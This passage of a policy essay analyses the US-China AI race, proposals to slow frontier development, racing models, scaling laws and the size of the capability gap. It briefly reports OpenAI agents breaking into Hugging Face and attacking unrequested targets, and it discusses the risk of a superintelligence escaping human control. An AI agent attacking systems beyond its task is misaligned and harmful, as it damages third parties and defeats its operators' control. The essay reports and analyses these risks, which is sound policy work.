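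He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI was increasingly building its own successors. And OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so they would have had no good way to use the extra time. He now thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

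His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

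Amodei still treated AI as a race. According to Bauschard, he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, and he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He also asked Washington to stop sales to China of powerful chips and the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry objected. Beijing seems to have little reason to welcome a plan in which America slows down only as far as it can while staying ahead.

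Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk also responded favourably, but Trump did not. Trump's slogan about whoever wins AI came from his posts that week, and The New York Times summarised his view as being that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

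Other critics disliked the plan for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down together. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, from the conservative think tank AEI, accepted that a slowdown was possible but said Washington would have to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, raised the practical problem that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI.

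On 29 September company leaders signed the accord that Compton reported alongside the renaming order. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. An accord among American rivals has one advantage over a promise by a single company, because if all of them take the same precaution, none falls behind the others. But this accord is voluntary, so a signatory can abandon it without breaking the law.

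In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a federal agency could extend. He wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or even its internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He opposes the approach of Order 14365, writing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers the objection about China by arguing that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter chip controls.

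Lifland thinks this is far too little. He expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead is nowhere near that long. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. But even Lifland, one of the strongest advocates of a pause, accepts part of the race argument. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing.

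### A ban and a lawsuit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the ban is broad enough to criminalize today's AI. Casar has since said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

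The race argument is much stronger against this bill than against California's reporting law. The bill would certainly slow frontier AI development while it was in force, and American law does not bind DeepSeek. The bill's supporters need to show either that China would stop too or that superintelligence is so dangerous that it hardly matters who builds it.

Other opponents of frontier development have gone to court. Claims Journal reported that on 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Judges usually weigh the harm to both sides before ordering a company to stop an activity, so the defendants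 could raise competition with China.

### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of the trade-off between speed and safety. In the version with two teams whose abilities are public, the leader's ability exceeds the follower's by Δ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher ability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

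Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much each team dislikes losing. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Or it can cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ and win, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. Overtaking is the better choice when

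*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

A leader who wants to stay in front can therefore afford safety of at most

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With hostility (*e*) at 0.5, a narrow lead of 0.1 allows safety of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.4 allows safety of 0.8 and cuts the chance to 20%, which supports the case for a large American lead. But reducing hostility works just as well, since even the narrow lead allows complete safety if *e* falls to 0.1.

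We can use the same payoffs to test the case against regulation. Suppose a law forces the leader, but not the follower, to choose *s* = 1. With *e* = 0.5, the follower overtakes the leader in both cases.

| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster without the law | Chance of disaster with it | Leader's payoff without the law | Leader's payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
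| 0.4 | 20% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.30 |

In the close race, the law hands victory to the rival, as its opponents fear, but the country that passed it is still better off because the rival no longer has to cut many corners to win, which makes a disaster much less likely. With a comfortable lead, the same law leaves the country worse off, although one that required safety of 0.8 would have done no harm. The result also depends on how bad losing is. With a lead of 0.1, the law stops being worthwhile once *e* rises above about 0.87. Someone who believes, as Bessent does, that nothing else would matter if China pulled away should therefore oppose the law even in a close race.

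The model is heavily simplified. It has one finish line and one winner, and each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. Teams cannot steal each other's work, share safety research, build up a lead over time or make an agreement. Both know the odds of disaster and fear it equally, whereas real developers disagree enormously about the danger. Its numbers are therefore not a forecast, but the model is useful for showing that a rule's effect depends on the lead, the hostility and the danger together, while opponents of regulation usually mention only the lead.

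The title of a 2025 RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, compares the race to a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so only an enforceable agreement can help. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, a team with a big enough lead can be careful without anyone's agreement. But they also found that teams can take greater risks when they know more about one another's abilities. If that is right, publishing who is ahead and by how much could make a race more dangerous.

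### The triple risk

Opponents of regulation usually consider only the risk that China will build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues identify three ways a country that races could lose: it may still be overtaken, it may set off a war, or it may lose control of what it builds. If a superintelligence escaped human control, both countries would lose, whichever had built it first.

The three risks also affect one another. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments can each believe they are ahead and may each think they could win a war. A government that fears falling behind has more reason to cut safety work and hand military decisions to machines. Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They conclude that the United States should work on safety alone and with others, and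 avoid provoking China into a race that it does not yet seem to have begun.

That is a good reply to anyone who assumes that speed carries no risk. It is less effective against someone who thinks China will race whatever America does, because then restraint lowers one risk and raises another. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that takes the case for slowing down seriously, also raises the concern that international limits could concentrate power in a few hands or unwisely give ground to authoritarian states.

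### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

Advocates of racing answer that a secure lead gives the leader time to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for a six-month pause relies on this idea, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula expresses it mathematically. The argument depends on how the leader will behave later, so the record of past leaders is relevant.

Companies have sometimes delayed a release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months making it safer before releasing it to the public. Anthropic had a working version of Claude that summer and held it back, partly because it feared speeding up the race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November and started the race anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Each time a company held back a model, it gave up customers or publicity for a while, but its researchers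 could keep using the model.

Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Anthropic's newest commitment is a better test of its willingness to make such sacrifices, because it restricts research as well as sales. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to build the next one. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks.

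A company has good reason not to do much more alone, since an American rival could overtake it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Using a national lead for safety would require the companies to slow down together, and some ways of doing that need government support. A leader who plans to use the lead this way will therefore probably need the sort of regulation that the race argument is used to block.

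No government has yet slowed its frontier AI developers on the grounds that its lead was large enough to allow it. When Amodei asked for a slowdown in September, Trump replied, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a lead makes a pause possible, but Trump gave the American lead as a reason to carry on.

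## Whether more computing power leads to superintelligence

Chip controls and faster permits for data centres matter most if computing power determines who can build superintelligence. The belief that it does rests on the scaling hypothesis, the view that AI becomes more capable mainly because developers train larger models on more data with more compute. People use the name for several different claims. The weakest is that extra compute improves models by a predictable amount. A stronger claim is that more compute will lead to superintelligence once researchers combine it with new methods. The strongest is that adding compute to existing methods will be enough.

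A national strategy that puts scale first can't rely on predictable improvement alone, because a model could improve predictably for decades without surpassing the best people at nearly everything. The strategy can still work even if superintelligence requires new methods as well as more computing power, as long as chips are scarcer than ideas. If ideas are scarcer, a government would get more from research grants and visas for scientists than from another data centre.

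### The Chinchilla law

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found a regular relationship between the size of a language model and how well it predicts text. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a bigger model and more training text. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

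L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each fragment, take the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, and then the negative natural logarithm of that probability. L is the average.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of word fragments in the training text.
- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can always know what a writer will put next.
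- A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited training.
- A and B set the size of these two penalties, while α and β set how fast they shrink.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. More compute cannot reduce E, so a developer can lower only the other two terms, which together make up the reducible loss.

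For a given amount of compute, C ≈ 6 × N × D, the loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula makes both penalties shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70, a cut of about 30%. The next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left. The last column below starts from about 6 × 10²³ operations, the amount used to train Chinchilla, which DeepMind built to test the formula.

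| Compute | Reducible loss remaining | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 1.93 |
| 10× | 70% | 1.86 |
| 100× | 49% | 1.81 |
| 1,000× | 35% | 1.77 |

Scale does help, then, but each step costs ten times as much as the last.

The same experiment showed how much compute a better method can save. DeepMind had already used about as much compute to train a model called Gopher, which had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but less than a quarter of the training text. Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests. By the formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.25 and Gopher's about 0.30. DeepMind would have needed roughly four times as much compute to get the same improvement without changing the balance between size and text.

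The law is less exact than it looks. Two of the paper's methods give very different estimates of how much text a model with a trillion parameters needs, 26.5 trillion fragments and 94.1 trillion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the law on larger training runs than those used to fit it, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

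Developers also no longer follow the best-known rule drawn from the law, which was to train on about 20 fragments of text per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio stays nearly constant only because α and β are roughly equal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio minimises the loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer, because each answer then costs less to produce.

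### Why loss is not capability

Loss is an average over all the text, and most of that text has little to do with difficult thinking. A model can lower its loss by getting better at spelling or at guessing commas. But a single false step invalidates a mathematical proof, however well the model predicted the other thousand steps. The formula predicts the average loss but doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at that loss.

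Small improvements in accuracy per step can also have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 13% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Progress that looks slow when measured by single steps can therefore turn a useless system into a useful one.

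The scaling law describes how closely a model can match text that people wrote, including their mistakes. Predicting an expert's next sentence may require much of the expert's knowledge, but the law does not show that a model trained this way would surpass the experts, as a superintelligence would have to.

### What developers have added

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four sources of progress that have all kept working: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra compute when a model is used, and software that turns models into agents. The Chinchilla law covers only pretraining.

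Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, explained the basic version of reinforcement learning in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025. The model works on a problem for perhaps thousands of steps and produces a solution, which a grader scores. Training then uses that one score to adjust every step that led to the solution. The model learns little for the amount of compute used, because it gets no feedback until it has finished. Sutskever had gathered from posts on social media that companies were already using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

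Longer reasoning uses compute after training. Before answering, the model writes out intermediate work, tries different approaches and discards the ones that fail. It can also attempt the whole problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a 95% chance of solving it within 300. But repeated attempts only help if there is a way to tell the correct answer from the wrong ones. A proof-checking program such as Lean can do that in mathematics, and a set of tests often can in programming, but business strategy has no equivalent.

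Agent software gives a model tools, a place to keep notes and permission to act. Several copies of the model can divide a large job, with some writing and others checking. This also takes compute, since a hundred agents use about a hundred times as much as one.

All these methods make extra chips more useful, so it is hard to separate scaling from improvements in method. Sutskever doubted that "scaling" was still the right word. He asked whether finding a completely different way to train models on the same computers would be scaling or just using the resources you have.

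### The critics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks they are too unreliable to become AGI by being made larger. In 2022 he tried to make this claim testable by offering to bet Elon Musk that AI would not pass a set of tests by 2029. Two of the tests were to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description and to convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Others joined in and raised the stakes to $500,000, but Musk did not reply.

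Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accepted a later version of Marcus's bet. Under the terms they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, AI must manage eight of ten tasks by the end of that year. These include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement. Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if AI falls short, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if it succeeds. Two months after agreeing the bet, Marcus wrote in Fortune that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI".

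Yann LeCun's objection to language models is about what they learn from. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta after 12 years to found AMI Labs, with a reported $1 billion from investors. According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he considers language models useful and good with sequences of symbols, but does not think they will lead to real intelligence. He wants to build "world models", which predict what will happen in the physical world if the system takes a certain action. According to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, AMI Labs uses a design called Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. It predicts a simplified description of what comes next, instead of every detail of the scene.

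*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study that LeCun published with Randall Balestriero on 29 October, in which a small model with well-chosen training data represented the world more accurately than a language model 660 times its size. The study is good evidence that size doesn't make up for the wrong data, but it doesn't mean the small model could do the large one's work, since specialised programs often beat much bigger general ones at their speciality.

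Sutskever helped create the approach he now doubts, which makes him the hardest of the critics to dismiss as an outsider. He called the years from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and told Patel that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the main problem was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins prizes, but becomes a worse programmer than a talented classmate who practised for 100. He also suspected that developers choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to pass.

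His explanation of why companies like scaling applies equally well to governments. Spending on data and compute is low-risk because it reliably produces a better model, whereas spending on research may produce nothing. A legislature can also count the chips it has paid for, but it can't order a new idea by a certain date.

### The AAAI survey

The most-cited evidence of expert opinion is a survey in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to van der Weij's summary on the forum LessWrong, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% were from companies. The Decoder adds that 53% were in North America, and lists weaknesses of current AI that the association's panel had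 identified, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events and causal reasoning.

The survey is strong evidence that many researchers doubted compute alone would be enough, but much weaker evidence about whether compute plus new methods would be. A researcher who expected AGI within five years, but thought it would take a new idea as well as many more chips, should have answered "unlikely". The question also covered all current AI approaches, not only language models, and respondents had to decide whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, both then advancing quickly, counted as current. Two thirds of the sample were academics, most of whom can't afford frontier-scale compute. They had less first-hand experience of its effects, but also less financial stake in the answer.

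Experts' forecasts from that period have held up poorly on at least one question. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a top unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054.

### What AI did in 2026

In September 2026 an OpenAI model settled one of the Millennium problems by proving that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" and give a fluid infinite speed at some points. Scientific American reported that the company had certified the proof in Lean. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model, Claude.

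On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Progress on tests was just as fast. FrontierMath is a set of 350 original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), a model gets a point only for a correct final answer, and the usual score covers the 300 problems outside the hardest tier.

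| Date | Best FrontierMath score |
|---|---|
| Late 2024, before OpenAI's o3 model | 2% |
| After o3 | 24% |
| End of 2025 | About 40% |
| September 2026 | 94% |

The first three figures come from Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, and the last from Todd. He had been more optimistic than most forecasters when he predicted 32% for the end of 2026. The median forecaster in a survey that Epoch AI reviewed was less cautious, expecting 40% by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right.

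Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In programming, Todd reports that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult problems, reached 53% by the end of 2025. He had predicted 23% by the end of 2026.

These results refute both the claim that progress had stalled and one of Marcus's judgements. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that AI would soon make this kind of progress in mathematics. Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

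Marcus's bet with Brundage is still open. Computer-checked proofs of this difficulty suggest that converting ordinary proofs into a form a computer can check is within reach, but the bet requires success on all 20 papers. The judges might also think the Riemann proof worthy of a Nobel Prize, but Alpöge contributed much more to it than the "little or no human involvement" the bet allows.

Sutskever's suspicion that developers train for the test could explain part of the rise on FrontierMath. It can't explain the proofs, since nobody had an answer to the Riemann hypothesis to train on. His point about practice is more convincing. Models that have practised mathematics an enormous amount have become extraordinary at it, as the first student in his analogy would have, but we can't infer from this how they will do at work they have practised less. Nobody has tested his doubt about a hundredfold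 increase in scale by making that increase and changing nothing else.

### How much came from scale

The 2026 results do not reveal how much of the progress came from compute and how much from method. To find out, a developer would have to train and run models with old and new methods on small and large amounts of compute, and publish all four results. Even then the answer might be ambiguous. Suppose the scores on some test were these invented ones:

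| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Small compute | 10% | 15% |
| Large compute | 20% | 60% |

Together, the chips and the method add 50 points. If the developer buys the chips first, they add 10 points and the method adds the other 40, so compute accounts for a fifth of the gain. If the method comes first, it adds 5 points and the chips add the other 45, so compute accounts for nine tenths. Both ways of dividing the gain are correct. Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts probably work somewhat like this, because they achieve little with a few chips and much more with many.

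The real record contains less information than this table. Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI had not disclosed the design, training or failure rate of the model behind its October release, so nobody could judge whether the advance would carry over to other subjects. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) has since supplied some of the missing information. It reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which means it solved or advanced about 9% of them. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute that took, or what the same compute would have achieved with the methods of 2024.

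Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis has the same gap. In August Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new related result. Three months later the proof was finished. Anthropic might have used a stronger model, much more computing time or simply better guidance from Alpöge, and each would have very different implications for a government deciding what to pay for.

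The evidence fits the view that compute leads to great ability when researchers combine it with new methods, but gives little support to the view that compute alone is enough. The leading developers did not rely on pretraining bigger models with the old methods, which is a problem for any strategy that focuses only on chips and expects new methods to follow. The evidence is equally a problem for critics who would spend less on chips, since nobody has shown that the new methods could have produced these results without an enormous supply of them.

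### What the critics say now

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that it needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, along with Lean and a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already written for Lean. Medicine and business have nothing similar. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess, a triumph of brute force that had few other uses, and maintains that AI is still not trustworthy enough for many jobs.

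Marcus makes a good point about checking, and he says he predicted in 2024 that methods with verifiable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. His comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers questions about tax. Marcus also objected that the proof was 250,000 pages long and hardly elegant. Three days later, a version appeared that cut the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000, and computer checks confirmed it, as Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

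OpenAI's October release shows that errors can get through when checking is incomplete. The company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Only about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so mathematicians have to read the rest. Few papers were withdrawn, but finding rare mistakes in polished prose takes readers a lot of work. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were unreliable in a more dangerous way.

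LeCun now also makes an exception for mathematics and programming. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world. According to IT Home's account of the talk, he makes the exception because code and mathematics consist of predictable sequences, while most of the world does not. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, or a robot that can do a task without training for it. The Korean news site iNews24 reports that he told reporters the same day that outside mathematics and software, today's AI only replays accumulated human knowledge.

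That exception is large because people build AI by programming and rely heavily on mathematics to improve it. A system limited to those two subjects might still help invent the methods LeCun thinks are missing. His examples of driving and housework are real weaknesses, but superintelligence is usually defined in terms of cognitive work, and a system could design a better robot before it could control one well.

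The critics have some support from the wider economy, where even Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on output or employment. That may be because companies are slow to change how they work, or because most jobs have nothing like Lean to catch AI's mistakes. More compute would do little to make companies change faster, but it might help with the mistakes if models learned to check their own work in subjects where no program can. Progress there would be better evidence for the scaling hypothesis than a proof of another famous theorem.

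## Whether the largest builder keeps its lead

If more compute, together with new methods, keeps producing better models, the country with the most chips will usually build the best model first, but its rivals may soon catch up or get more value from slightly worse models. The United States has the most chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up there and about 10% in China. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind.

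### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI merges the results of many tests into one index of capability. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the values together lets researchers compare models evaluated on different tests, if the tests overlap enough. The method's weak point is that it assumes one number can describe everything a model can do.

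The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a similar method, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it chose its tests in advance and included two that are not public. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured the gap in hacking skills alone, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate. The lowest figures come from the commentators Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, and Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI, whose view appears in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

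| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | The same model, judged by its maker | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
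| Graylin, spring 2026 | Chinese and American models | 2 to 3 months |
| Fedasiuk, after July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | Close to a matter of weeks |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's, it resembled GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of CAISI's results show how this can happen:

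| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

The first two tests have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. On CAISI's overall scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

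News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in April, citing Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, down from 9% a month earlier. Such figures can show that a gap is shrinking, but they depend on the scale used and don't show how long the follower would need to catch up.

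Even with a good index, analysts have to convert the gap from points into months. Epoch AI's four-month gap for open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on its index. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. Models improve in jumps, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so the answer also depends on whether an analyst counts from the last leading model that the follower has matched, from the next one it hasn't, or between two smooth trend lines.

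The gap also varies by skill. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at coding the visible parts of websites. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of attacks on the Chrome browser's software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models averaged 20 successes. These results are preliminary, but they are a good reason not to judge a model by its coding alone.

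American developers have since released stronger models. In September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra scored four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that K3 had trailed in July. That is a little over three months of progress at the usual rate. All these comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released. A fair estimate of the gap in late 2026 is therefore several months, smaller in everyday coding and larger in hacking. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

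### What DeepSeek's R1 cost

DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known model to reason at length before answering. American technology shares lost $1 trillion, as Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Much of the alarm came from reports that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million.

That figure came from the company's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It noted in the report that the figure covered V3's official training but not the earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, the cost of buying the chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000.

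The omission of experiments is large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that AI companies use most of their compute on experiments, and that even Zhipu and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers, spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. R1 was therefore good evidence that a follower can reproduce a major advance within months using much less compute, though it gave no evidence that anyone could have made the advance first for $6 million.

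### How followers catch up

A follower saves money because the leader has already found out what works. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy DeepSeek's published methods too, and they pay researchers better. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around twice DeepSeek's after adjusting for prices, and doubts that copying ideas could make up for having a tenth of the compute.

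Open weights let a company start from somebody else's finished model. Graylin gives the example of Cursor, an American company that built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, building on them helps other companies reach China's level but can't take Chinese developers beyond it.

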